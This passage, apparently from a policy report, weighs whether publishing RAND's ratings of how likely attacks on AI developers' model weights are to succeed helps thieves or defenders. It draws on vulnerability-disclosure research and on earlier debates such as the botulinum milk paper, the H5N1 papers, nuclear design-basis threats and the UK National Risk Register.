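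The calculation exaggerates the danger when attempts aren't independent. Suppose half of all companies have a certain weakness, and an attack succeeds 40 percent of the time where the weakness exists. One attempt on a company chosen at random has a 20 percent chance of succeeding. Ten attempts on that company have only about a 50 percent chance of at least one success, because half the time there is nothing to exploit. If attackers spread them over ten companies, the chance of at least one success returns to 89 percent. The table may therefore overstate the risk to a single developer, but it doesn't overstate the risk to the industry as a whole.

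The problem mainly affects the columns for amateurs and lone professionals, which contain most of the 1s. These attackers also far outnumber states. A company that stops at SL2 may have no special defence against bribery because a lone professional is rated 1 for it, but several might try.

To prevent this mistake, RAND warns about repeated attempts in its guide to the ratings. The warning works well for people who read the guide, but the table is easy to copy into a slide without it.

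### When the ratings go out of date

The list of attack vectors has already changed. VentureBeat reported that the interim version in 2023 had 40, while the final report a year later had 38. The ratings may change faster. Nevo told RAND in July 2026 that AI models able to carry out a whole cyberattack for an unskilled user could spread within a year.

Under RAND's rule, the defences should change when the ratings do. If AI gave amateurs the abilities of a lone professional, the five routes that now call for a first defence at SL2 would need one at SL1. These routes include finding unknown software flaws and tampering with the code a company builds on. A company that had installed everything on the 2024 list for SL1 might then no longer meet the definition of SL1, which is a system that can likely stop amateurs.

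RAND says that the ratings describe what was feasible at the time of writing and that the lists of defences will probably need correcting over time. It expects its advice on AI-specific attacks to change especially quickly. These warnings protect a careful reader, but they don't help a company whose contract or safety policy refers to the 2024 list unless someone also updates that document.

### Checklists and judgment

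A company given a list of defences for each level may also install them without thinking about what else it needs. RAND accepts this risk in choosing to be fairly prescriptive. It says that a framework that is too flexible may let a company follow every instruction and remain insecure, while one that is too prescriptive may draw attention away from the company's particular needs. RAND insists that its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and that they should inform a security team's decisions without replacing them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also say that nobody should use their lists as a compliance checklist.

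If a government adopts RAND's levels, companies will have a strong reason to treat the lists as checklists, even if RAND tells them not to. Inspectors need something definite to check, and the regulatory options that Mitch and colleagues describe involve audits, certificates and, in the strictest case, penalties.

Publishing the ratings may reduce this danger, because they help explain what each defence is for. One row covers physical access to devices in other locations, such as a laptop in a hotel room. A company that never lets sensitive devices leave its building has less need for defences against that attack and can use the table to explain to an inspector why it spent the money elsewhere. With only a checklist, it would have to install those defences anyway or fail the inspection.

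But a company can also treat the ratings as a checklist and defend only against attacks rated 4 or 5. RAND warns that separate attack vectors can often act as independent paths to the weights. A thief who finds an unguarded spare copy of the weights can steal it, however good the rest of the security is.

Caveats also tend to disappear as people repeat the results. RAND defines SL2 as a system that can "likely thwart most" professional opportunistic efforts. In the sprint proposal, Nevo writes that SL2 would secure DeepMind's models against such efforts. If Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, dropped both "likely" and "most" within about a year, busy officials will probably do the same.

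## What does the record of software vulnerability disclosure show?

Thefts of model weights are too rare to measure whether publishing feasibility ratings makes them more or less likely. Software flaws have a much longer record. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) counts more than 418,000 entries as of November 2026 in CVE, the main public register of known flaws. Researchers have spent two decades studying what attackers and software companies do once a flaw becomes public.

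### From secrecy to deadlines

Someone who finds a flaw in a company's software can keep quiet, tell the company (the vendor), or tell everyone. In the early days, people usually told the vendor, or a go-between such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, and kept the details secret until a patch was ready. Vendors had little reason to hurry, because their customers didn't know anything was wrong.

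Some researchers lost patience and turned to full disclosure. They posted the details on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, sometimes with working attack code, whether or not a patch existed. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, point out that supporters of full disclosure count on a rise in attacks to give the vendor a reason to act. Until a patch arrives, users are exposed to attackers who already have the details.

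Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between secrecy and instant publication, in which the finder tells the vendor about a flaw privately but sets a date for publishing it. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, cite an earlier theoretical model in which neither extreme is best and a well-chosen deadline pushes the vendor to deliver a patch in time. They also cite a 2005 study by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, which used records from CERT and the security website SecurityFocus and found that early disclosure led vendors to release patches sooner. Vendors were quicker still to patch flaws that CERT had disclosed, though this may partly reflect the kind of flaw CERT handled. Another study they cite found that vendors lose market value when a flaw in their products becomes public, which helps explain why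 a deadline works.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, set one of the best-known disclosure deadlines. From 2021 it gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and customers another 30 to install the patch, as Silvanovich explains in *Policy and Disclosure* (2026).

### Attacks before and after publication

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang used honeypots to study how attackers respond to disclosure. Honeypots are decoy computers with no legitimate users, so attacks on them are easy to recognise. The researchers recorded the traffic to 14 honeypots in nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003, and matched it to known signs of attacks on 328 randomly chosen flaws. In each period, a flaw was either secret, published without a patch, or patched.

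In their simplest comparison, they estimated that publishing a flaw added 0.74 attacks a day on a host, and that patching an already public flaw prevented 0.48. Both estimates appear to contain a sign error. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day in the third period to 0.28 in the fourth, but they counted this as a rise of 1.96. With the sign corrected, the estimated effect of publication drops to about 0.25 attacks a day and that of patching to roughly zero.

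Arora and colleagues put more trust in a regression that compares each flaw with itself over time. In that regression, attacks rose by 0.11 per day after publication and by another 0.17 per day once a patch was out. So publication attracted attackers, but probably much less than the headline figure suggests. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks.

Patches helped attackers too, because a patch shows where the flaw was. When a vendor published a flaw and its patch together, the first attack came after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days when there was no patch. But in a regression that controlled for elapsed time, patching a known flaw reduced attacks in the longer run.

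Arora and colleagues acknowledge that honeypots can't show attacks aimed at a particular organisation or attacks by its own employees. Those attacks matter most to a company guarding model weights.

Bilge and Dumitras searched records from 11 million real computers running Symantec's security software for zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before anyone has disclosed it. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used in this way between 2008 and 2011. Nobody had previously linked 11 of these flaws to zero-day attacks. The attacks stayed secret for between 19 days and 30 months, averaging 312 days. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

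This huge range is the most striking evidence against disclosure, but the counts before and after disclosure aren't quite the same measure. The earlier ones are of downloads of malicious files, while the later ones are of detections by Symantec's anti-virus software. The software also caught many of the later attacks, whereas victims had almost no defence before disclosure. Fifteen of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million machines while they were secret, so disclosure typically turned a small number of attacks that were very hard to stop into a large number that were much easier to stop.

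Timing may also explain some of the increase. According to a Temple University summary of the study that compared full with limited disclosure, full disclosure brought attacks forward and spread them to more targets but left their total volume unchanged. Attackers exploited the flaw more heavily but for less time. This is still bad for users who haven't had time to install the patch.

### How quickly attackers move now

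Attackers seem to have become much faster at exploiting flaws. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives Google's figures for the average time between a patch and the first attack on the flaw it fixes. It was 63 days in 2018, minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025. A negative figure means the first attack came, on average, before the patch. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), using a different dataset, puts the median time from disclosure to exploitation at zero in 2025.

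Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation and got a very different result. Where the evidence followed disclosure, it came a median of 298 days later. The delay is this long mainly because most of their dates record when somebody added the flaw to a catalogue, which may be years after the first attack. In their first attempt, 40 percent of the supposed attack dates were actually the dates when someone published attack code. Google's investigators date attacks from their own casework, which probably overrepresents serious break-ins. The trend towards faster attacks is probably real, but no single figure for the delay is very reliable.

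These averages also leave out the flaws that attackers never use, which are the great majority. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, looked at flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026 and found evidence by October 2026 that attackers had exploited 1.4 to 2.4 percent of them, depending on the group of vendors.

A negative delay weakens one argument against disclosure. If attackers are already using a flaw when it becomes public, publication can't have given them the idea, and it could have helped only the attackers who came later.

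AI was probably not the main reason for the change up to 2025. Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026* that Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and that most successful break-ins still came from basic human and systemic failures. By spring 2026, the evidence pointed more towards AI. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how AI helped someone turn a patch into a working exploit in half an hour, a task that used to take experienced engineers days. It also reports that the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed to a five-day embargo on a Linux flaw so that Linux distributors could prepare patches together, but other people independently found the flaw and broke the embargo within hours.

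### Shorter deadlines

Project Zero and Anthropic both cut their deadlines in November 2026 and gave AI as the reason. Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days immediately, so it now publishes 90 days after telling the vendor. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Silvanovich argues that AI makes it more likely that several people will find the same flaw, and that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Withholding details after the patch would then protect nobody and might give users a false sense of safety.

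Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the company's 90-day disclosure deadline to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others. The change applies to flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. Like Project Zero, Anthropic says that different people are finding the same flaws more often. But it will still hold back the full technical details for 30 days after a patch appears, down from 45, whereas Project Zero no longer sees any value in such a delay. Project Zero also uses one deadline for all flaws, on the grounds that a flaw's severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it.

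Neither organisation favours publishing flaws immediately. The vendors that Project Zero consulted worried that a sudden change to the deadline would expose flaws they couldn't yet fix. They also warned that if a deadline was too tight, they might fix a minor flaw that had a deadline before a worse one that didn't, or give up trying to meet the deadline. Project Zero therefore chose to shorten its deadline in stages.

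Keeping a software flaw secret is becoming less useful because other people can find the same flaw by searching the same code. This applies much less to feasibility ratings, because searching code does not reveal how often bribery works.

### More flaws, but not more attacks

The best recent evidence on whether disclosure leads to attacks comes from Project Glasswing. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of large American organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. Mosk compared companies in this group with Chinese technology companies, which couldn't use the model, before and after the launch. Disclosures by the companies with access more than doubled relative to those by the Chinese companies, an increase of about 36 flaws per company per month.

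Mosk found no sign that attacks rose along with disclosures, as they should have if every disclosure gave attackers a useful opportunity. Both before and after the launch, the companies with access disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. These numbers are large enough to rule out a doubling of attacks, but too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall. Mosk limited this comparison to 26 large companies outside China because evidence of attacks on Chinese products tends to appear much later.

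Public attack code increased by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures, so the extra flaws weren't useless to attackers. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the flaws they expect to gain the most from.

This is less reassuring about publishing ratings than about disclosing more flaws. If attackers already have more openings than they can use, another would help them little, but advice about which to choose could help them more, which is the attention hazard that RAND's table poses.

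### Scores, forecasts and catalogues

Publications that rate or sort attacks are more like RAND's table than disclosures of individual flaws are. Computer security has several such publications, and most are free to anyone.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. Part of the score measures how easy the flaw is to exploit, including whether an attacker can do so over a network and whether the attack requires an account or a user's help. The method is public, and so are the scores for most well-known flaws. Security teams use the scores to decide what to patch first, but attackers may ignore a flaw even if it is easy to exploit.

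The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is meant to fill that gap by estimating the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which also runs CVSS, publishes new scores every day. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that FIRST has described its general method in an academic paper but doesn't share the underlying data, the model or the source code. Attackers can therefore see the forecast for any flaw, but not all the evidence behind it.

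*When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) explains that when two flaws have similar CVSS scores, a security team may first patch the one with the higher EPSS score. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) cites research in which EPSS significantly outperformed CVSS on efficiency and coverage. Efficiency is the share of the flaws a team chose to patch that attackers later exploited, and coverage is the share of all exploited flaws that the team chose to patch. If a team patches 500 flaws, including 50 of the 100 that attackers later exploit, its efficiency is 10 percent and its coverage is 50 percent.

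EPSS also misses a lot. *FORGE* (2026) cites two analyses which found that serious flaws often had a low score, or none, when the US government confirmed that attackers were using them. EPSS relies partly on signs such as published attack code and attacks that security companies have already seen. Much of what an attacker could learn from it is therefore what other attackers are doing. By contrast, a gang could learn from RAND's OC3 column about methods it has never tried.

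The government confirmations come from the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) started on 3 November 2021. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy count 287 flaws in it on its first day and 1,766 five years later. Federal civilian agencies must fix the listed flaws by set dates, and many companies also use the list. CISA updates it by hand, usually only on working days, so a flaw that becomes known at a weekend may take two or three days to appear, according to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026).

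Attackers can learn from a KEV listing that a flaw works against real targets, and they can get similar confirmation from the rows that RAND included based on expert testimony. But CISA lists a flaw only when defenders have a clear action to take, such as installing a patch or disconnecting the product, while RAND did not require this to include a row.

MITRE ATT&CK is the closest of the four to RAND's table in layout, but it doesn't estimate how often an attack technique succeeds. MITRE, an American non-profit, publishes it as a catalogue of techniques that attackers use, mapped to the named groups that have used them, with references to public reports. Security teams use it to check which techniques they would notice and to rehearse an attack by a particular group. A new gang could use it to imitate an experienced one, which Bostrom calls a template hazard.

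| Publication | What it gives | Separate entries for different attackers | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | Severity of a flaw, including how easy it is to exploit | No | Technical features of the flaw |
| EPSS | Chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days | No | Statistical model using data on past attacks |
| KEV | Whether attackers have used a flaw | No | Evidence of real attacks |
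| MITRE ATT&CK | Techniques that a group has used | Yes, named groups | Public reports of attacks |
| RAND's table | Chance that an operation succeeds by a given route | Yes, five classes | Expert judgment |

RAND's table gives probabilities, like EPSS, and is arranged by attacker, like ATT&CK. The long practice of publishing EPSS and ATT&CK is an argument for publishing the table, but neither is a precedent for telling a criminal syndicate how its chances of success through bribery compare with its chances through hacking. EPSS users can also check last month's forecasts against what attackers then did, but too few thefts are known for anyone to check RAND's ratings that way.

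### Whether attackers use the scores

Attackers pay attention to new disclosures. Bilge and Dumitras found that, of the flaws disclosed between 2008 and 2011 that attackers eventually used in malicious files, 42 percent were attacked within 30 days of disclosure. It is much harder to tell whether attackers also consult the scores.

High-scoring flaws would attract attackers even if the scores weren't published, so it is hard to tell whether publishing them leads to attacks. FIRST designs EPSS to predict attacks, so a match between scores and attacks doesn't show that the scores caused any of them. An attacker doesn't need a CVSS score to prefer a flaw that is easy to exploit. CISA adds a flaw to KEV only after attackers have used it, and later attacks might come from the listing or from word spreading among criminals. ATT&CK records what a group did but doesn't record where the group got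 the idea.

Mosk provides some indirect evidence about EPSS. The extra flaws that companies disclosed during Project Glasswing had about the same average scores as earlier ones. Based on the scores, attacks should therefore have risen with disclosures, but Mosk detected no rise. The data can't show whether attackers ignored the scores or used them to pick the same number of targets from a longer list.

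A better test would look at flaws whose scores changed for a reason unrelated to the flaws, such as FIRST's revision of the EPSS model in June 2026. If attacks then increased on the flaws whose scores the revision had raised, that would suggest attackers were following the scores. But Mosk found that the revision barely changed the average score, so there may be too little change to study.

### Applying the record to bribery and break-ins

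The most important difference between a software flaw and a feasibility rating is that the rating comes with no exploit. Bilge and Dumitras found that after a flaw was disclosed, the number of different malicious files that used it rose by a factor of at least 183, probably because attackers were reusing code that already worked. A gang that reads that bribery has a feasibility rating of 4 gets nothing it can reuse in this way. This difference favours publication, and is a good reason not to expect anything like a 100,000-fold increase in attempts to steal weights.

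It also matters because defenders couldn't cope with such an increase. Under the break-even formula, if publication doubles the number of attempts, defenders have to halve each attempt's chance of success. If it multiplies attempts by 100,000, they have to cut that chance by 99.999 percent. A good patch can do that on any computer that installs it, because it removes the flaw, but no programme against bribery could achieve nearly as large a cut. Publishing ratings is therefore safe only if it increases attempts by far less than disclosing a flaw can.

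The lack of a patch counts against publication. Coordinated disclosure assumes that someone can fix the problem within one to three months, and even its strongest supporters relax the deadline when this isn't true. Project Zero made exceptions for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors, and says it will make others. Anthropic will agree to a longer timetable for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. The defences against states that take longest to put in place, such as shielded rooms, are closer to these cases than to an ordinary software update, so there is more reason to be cautious about publishing the ratings for state attackers.

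But the lack of a patch helps defenders in one way, because anyone can download a software patch and use it to work out the flaw. This is why the first attacks in the honeypot study came sooner when a patch was available. If an AI developer starts requiring two people to approve any copying of its weights, attackers have nothing to download, though visible changes such as building work can still give them clues.

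A deadline also pressures one vendor to fix one flaw by a set date. RAND's table names no company and sets no date, so a developer that ignores it faces no particular embarrassment. The studies of vendors therefore provide little evidence on whether ratings make AI companies improve their security faster. Supporters of publishing need other evidence on this point, such as companies' own accounts of how they used the table.

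The small number of defenders is also a reason not to publish, because RAND could brief them privately. Project Glasswing suggests that helping a small group can work, since its members found many more flaws in their own products and took no longer than before to fix them. However, companies outside the group were at a disadvantage. Some may have benefited when outside researchers moved on to their code, but Chinese and Russian firms had no access to the model at all. A private briefing from RAND could similarly leave out newer developers.

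On the other hand, an AI developer can act on a warning more directly than most software users, because it runs its own systems and doesn't have to persuade millions of customers to install anything. Much of the harm after a software disclosure comes from the delay between when a patch is released and when customers install it. An AI developer avoids that delay, though it has others of its own.

In this record, weight theft most resembles attacks that exploit a flaw before it is disclosed. A few capable attackers secretly used such flaws against a few chosen targets, for ten months on average. The attacks lasted that long because the victims didn't know what to look for. If spies or criminals already have a reliable way into AI companies, keeping quiet about it helps them in the same way. But the victims of those attacks needed to know about a particular flaw, and a rating of 5 for social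 engineering is a much vaguer warning.

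## What happened when other fields published or withheld attack assessments?

A software flaw usually gets a patch within months, but many weaknesses in other fields don't get fixed that quickly, and people have had to decide whether to publish assessments of those too. One of the fiercest arguments was over whether to publish an assessment of weaknesses in the milk supply.

### The milk paper

In 2005 Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University estimated how many people terrorists could harm by putting botulinum toxin, a nerve poison, into the American milk supply. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) planned to publish their paper in late May, but the US Department of Health and Human Services asked the journal to pull it. ScienceNow's *HHS Asks PNAS to Pull Bioterrorism Paper* called the request unprecedented. Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the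 department, argued that the paper could be a "road map for terrorists".

PNAS already had a policy for such papers. The Journal Editors and Authors Group's *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003) said that an editor may occasionally conclude that a paper's potential harm outweighs its benefits, and should then have it changed or not publish it. This had rarely happened. Before the milk paper, Campbell reported in *Dual Use Results and Scientific Journals*, PNAS had handled more than 100 papers on the most dangerous class of agents without delaying, changing or refusing any on security grounds. The American Society for Microbiology had reviewed more than 500 papers on dangerous agents and withheld none.

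PNAS held the milk paper for about a month, then published it without substantive changes (Check, 2005, *Bioterror paper gets online*). Bruce Alberts, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, gave the reasons in an editorial that Reason's *Bioterrorism* quotes at length. He argued that ideas for better defences, such as a better test for the toxin in milk, often come from unexpected people, who can contribute only if they can read the analysis. He also argued that state governments and the public need to understand the real dangers, and that the federal government could badly overestimate or underestimate a threat if only government contractors made such calculations, in secret. He thought the paper gave terrorists little, because they could find all its critical information with a simple Google search.

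The department still disagreed. According to HealthDay's *Bioterrorists Could Poison Milk Supply With Botulism*, it pointed out that the department, not the Academy, would have to deal with any dire consequences of publication. That is a fair complaint, and AI companies could make it about RAND, which would lose little if a thief used its table successfully.

The two sides also disagreed about what defenders were already doing. Wein told Check that neither the food industry nor the government had perceptibly moved to guard against deliberate attacks. Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association replied in *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply* (2006), a collection of workshop papers from the Institute of Medicine. He wrote that the Food and Drug Administration had raised this threat with the industry in 2002 and that dairies had been improving their security ever since, without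 publicity and sometimes under nondisclosure agreements. Wein accepted that changes to pasteurisation since 2001 might mean his estimates were too high, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005).

Secrecy had therefore contributed to the problem Alberts described. Wein and Liu couldn't account for security work they didn't know about, or for government research that Detlefsen says contradicted one of their assumptions but was never made public. Once the paper was out, people who knew more could correct it. Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons specialist at the University of Maryland, argued at the same workshop that Wein had greatly exaggerated how easily terrorists could obtain and use the toxin.

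But the correction reached far fewer people than the alarm. Detlefsen counted more than 500 newspapers that ran the story, and the government's attempt to stop the paper must have been part of the reason. Al-Qaeda's interest in anthrax suggests that an exaggerated warning, like an accurate one, can attract attackers.

It is unclear whether the paper improved the defence of milk. The United States later adopted a rule on protecting food from deliberate contamination (Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security, 2017), but the rule covers far more than milk and had many other causes. According to the same article, an intentional attack on the sector "has yet to occur".

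### The bird flu papers

The milk paper appeared shortly before the first meeting of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel the US government set up to advise on research that could be misused. Six years later the board faced a harder case with two papers, submitted to *Science* and *Nature*, on how H5N1 bird flu could become able to spread between mammals. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had done the research, both with US government funding.

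On 21 November 2011, after more than 24 hours of conference calls, the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that the board had never recommended such a restriction before. The board feared bioterrorism. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reports that it also feared the details would lead more laboratories to work on the viruses, which would make an accidental release more likely.

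A panel convened by the World Health Organization disagreed in February 2012 and supported full publication, as MDedge's *U.S. Biosecurity Board Synchs with WHO on H5N1 Flu Papers* describes. The American board met again and reversed its advice on 30 March. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote for Kawaoka's paper and a 12 to 6 vote for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared later that year.

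The second time, the board reviewed revised manuscripts from both teams. It had also seen unpublished data on the disease and relevant security information, according to Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NIH Statement* (2012). It still wanted clarifications in Fouchier's paper, and it wanted some of what Fouchier had told it in the meeting kept out of print, as CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) reports. Even then, a third of the members who voted on that paper opposed publication. The reversal shows that expert opinion can change quickly when the evidence changes, but it is much weaker evidence that restricting the methods would have been wrong.

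The case also differs from RAND's table in two ways. The disputed parts of the papers were methods that another laboratory could repeat, while RAND's ratings don't tell a thief how to carry out an attack. The board also worried about accidents, but a security team studying the table can't cause an accidental theft.

### RAND's three filters

The milk dispute turned on Alberts's claim that terrorists could already find the information elsewhere. Nobody had an agreed way of testing such a claim, although RAND had proposed one for maps the year before. After the attacks of September 2001, American agencies had hurriedly removed geographical information from their websites in case it helped terrorists. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the US Geological Survey wanted to know whether this made sense. In *Mapping the Risks* (2004), John Baker and colleagues at RAND suggested putting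 each piece of information through three filters, in order:

1. Is it useful to an attacker for choosing a target or planning an attack?
2. Is it unique, or could the attacker get the same thing elsewhere, including by going to look at the place?
3. Do the security benefits of restricting it exceed the costs to everyone else who uses it?

Information that fails either of the first two filters can stay public, and officials need to weigh benefits and costs only for the rest.

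The researchers then tried the first two filters on real data. They searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 programmes and offices, at 30 agencies and departments, that published geographical information. They picked 629 datasets from these sources that seemed most likely to contain sensitive information. Fewer than 6 percent of the datasets (at most 37) looked useful to an attacker. Fewer than 1 percent (at most six) looked both useful and unique, and agencies had already withdrawn those. The researchers found no dataset that an attacker would need. They also looked at more than 300 non-federal sources and found that companies, universities, states and private citizens often published the same information or better.

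These numbers are the best evidence from any of the five cases that officials can overestimate what a publication gives away. Since the researchers looked for sensitive datasets, the share among all federal data was probably smaller. But they made the judgments themselves by imagining attacks, rather than asking people to plan attacks with and without the data. They also left out the risk of someone combining harmless pieces from several sources into something sensitive. RAND's *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* warns that the findings don't rule out misuse.

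The third filter was the hardest to apply. People who live near a gas pipeline need to know where it runs, but the researchers found no accepted way to value that knowledge. They could only recommend that senior officials somewhat removed from the interested parties make the judgment.

RAND's later table of attacks on AI companies would do worse on this test than most of the maps did. A crime syndicate could use the table to choose an attack route. Most of the routes are familiar, but a comparison of them was hard to find elsewhere in 2024. The table would therefore probably reach the third filter.

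*Mapping the Risks* also made one exception to its view that information that helps attackers choose a target is rarely worth restricting. It advised more care with anything that reveals a weakness "not obvious or widely known", such as a choke point in a power grid. The closest matches in the table of attacks on AI companies are the few rows that RAND included based on confidential testimony.

### A public threat with secret numbers

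For decades, American nuclear regulators have published some information about attackers and kept the rest secret. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires nuclear power plants, and certain sites that handle nuclear fuel, to defend against a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat. The NRC has included one in its public regulations since 1979. One version covers sabotage and another covers the theft of nuclear material.

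The rule's public text describes attackers only in general terms. NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2005), a proposal to revise the rule, explains that the details are in "adversary characteristics documents", which plant operators can read and use to plan their defences but the public can't see. Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* says that the threat covers the number of attackers and their training, weapons and tactics, and that the specifics are classified. The NRC explained that it bases the threat on assessments made with the intelligence agencies and the police, and that it can't legally disclose those assessments.

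The main dispute has been over whether the NRC should make plants prepare for larger and more capable attacks, as critics have said for years. They can argue about the general characteristics of the threat, and the NRC invited public comments on its 2005 proposal before issuing the final rule in 2007. But they can't check the number of attackers a plant must be ready for. The NRC partly makes up for this by testing plants' defences in mock attacks.

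RAND, by contrast, published the figures for people, time and money in its classes of attacker, which are the kind of detail the NRC keeps secret. Secrecy makes sense if the figure is a legal threshold. If a plant's guards had to be able to defeat five attackers, a group that knew this would bring eight. RAND's figures don't bind any company, so a thief can't use them to work out how strong a particular company's defences are. But once a company says it has reached SL3, an attacker knows how large an operation to bring.

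Under federal rules reproduced by FindLaw, inspection reports that reveal uncorrected weaknesses in a plant's security are also protected from disclosure. Once a weakness is corrected, the NRC can release details after considering, among other things, whether other plants have similar systems. The rules resemble coordinated disclosure in software but set no deadline, so a plant that is slow to fix a problem doesn't risk having it publicized.

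Outsiders cannot tell whether the secrecy has prevented an attack. The arrangement has at least proved workable, since the current regulations still describe the threat publicly and the NRC still withholds most of its analysis.

### Ratings from a classified assessment

The closest official counterpart to RAND's table is the UK's National Risk Register, which gives numerical ratings to attacks as well as natural disasters. The newest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), appeared on 14 July 2026 and describes the register as the external version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. The 2026 edition rates 95 risks, including terrorist attacks in public places, cyberattacks, floods and pandemics. One of the new entries is a cyberattack on data infrastructure.

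The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that each risk gets a score from 1 to 5 for its impact and another for its likelihood.

| Score | Likelihood in the UK register | Chance of success in RAND's table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 0.2% | Up to 20% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 20–40% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 40–60% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 60–80% |
| 5 | More than 25% | More than 80% |

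The register covers malicious risks over two years and other risks over five, because malicious threats can change faster. Its scale makes much finer distinctions between unlikely events than RAND's, so a low score is less likely to falsely reassure readers.

An attacker would learn less from the register, though, because its likelihood scores combine the chance that somebody tries an attack with the chance that they succeed. A likelihood of 1 percent could mean a 1 percent chance that anyone tries an attack that is almost certain to work, or it could mean ten attempts that each have a 0.1 percent chance of success. A terrorist couldn't tell which from the score. RAND's ratings give the chance of success for each attempt, which is what an attacker needs.

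The government has become more willing to publish over time. The first register came out in 2008, but the 2023 edition was the first to follow the structure and content of the classified assessment. The UK government (2023) said it had declassified more than ever before, under a policy of being "transparent by default". The 2023 edition still left out highly sensitive information in a small number of cases, for national security or commercial reasons. The 2026 guide also says that some highly sensitive areas are missing, and neither document identifies the missing material.

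The government is this open because it can't deal with emergencies alone. Hospitals, water companies, charities and small businesses all have to prepare, and no private briefing could reach them all. This argument is much weaker for theft of model weights, because a few companies do most of the defending.

The guide lists three of the terrorist attacks Britain has suffered since 2008, the latest at Golders Green in 2026. These attacks don't show that the register helped the attackers, because terrorists attacked public places long before it existed. It may be more telling that officials with access to secret intelligence about attackers have kept expanding the register. Those officials could still be wrong, and a government that has promised transparency may find it awkward to publish less.

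### How close are the precedents?

A table of attacks on AI companies resembles each of the five cases in some ways but none of them closely.

| Publication | How specific is it? | Is there a defence? | Who could use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk paper | One supply chain, with a model of the harm | Yes, and dairies had begun to adopt it | Disputed; critics thought very few |
| Federal maps | Real places | Varies, and most sites can't move | Many groups, but most have other sources |
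| Nuclear threat | General traits in public, details in secret | Yes, and the law requires it | Few groups |
| UK risk register | National scenarios | Partly; much of it is preparation for the aftermath | Anyone from a lone terrorist to a state |
| Bird flu papers | Methods and data | Slow and incomplete | Few laboratories |
| RAND's table | 38 routes into an average company | Yes for most digital routes, but slow against states | Mainly syndicates and less experienced states |

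RAND's table is far less specific than the bird flu papers. The federal maps showed real places and still revealed little, so the table's lack of detail is a strong argument for publishing it. The best comparison for how available a defence is depends on the attacker. Protecting against a syndicate is like protecting milk, because a small industry can adopt most of the measures fairly quickly if someone makes it care. Protecting against a state is more like guarding a nuclear plant, where officials have chosen to keep the details secret.

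The number of possible attackers is harder to compare across fields. Few people could repeat the bird flu work, but one success could have harmed the whole world. Many more could try to bribe an AI developer's engineer, though most would fail. Having few possible attackers is reassuring only if each attack does limited harm, and people disagree about how much harm a stolen model could do.

None of the five cases involved publishing the chance that a particular class of attacker would succeed by a particular route. The UK register comes closest, but it leaves out the attacker and the chance that any one attempt would succeed.

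### What no known attack can show

Nothing bad appears to have happened as a result of the milk paper. People who defend such publications often make this point, but here it proves little, because attacks on food were already so rare. Leitenberg counted only two cases since 1945 in which anyone had deliberately added a germ or toxin to American food. The more serious one, in Oregon in 1984, made 751 people ill.

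Two attacks in about 60 years is one every 30 years. At that rate, we would expect 0.4 attacks in the 12 years after the paper appeared. If attacks happen independently, the chance of seeing none in that time is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent. The same calculation can give the chance of seeing none if the paper had made attacks more common.

| Effect of the paper on the rate of attacks | Expected attacks in 12 years | Chance of seeing none |
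|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0.4 | 67% |
| Doubled | 0.8 | 45% |
| Five times higher | 2 | 14% |
| Ten times higher | 4 | 2% |

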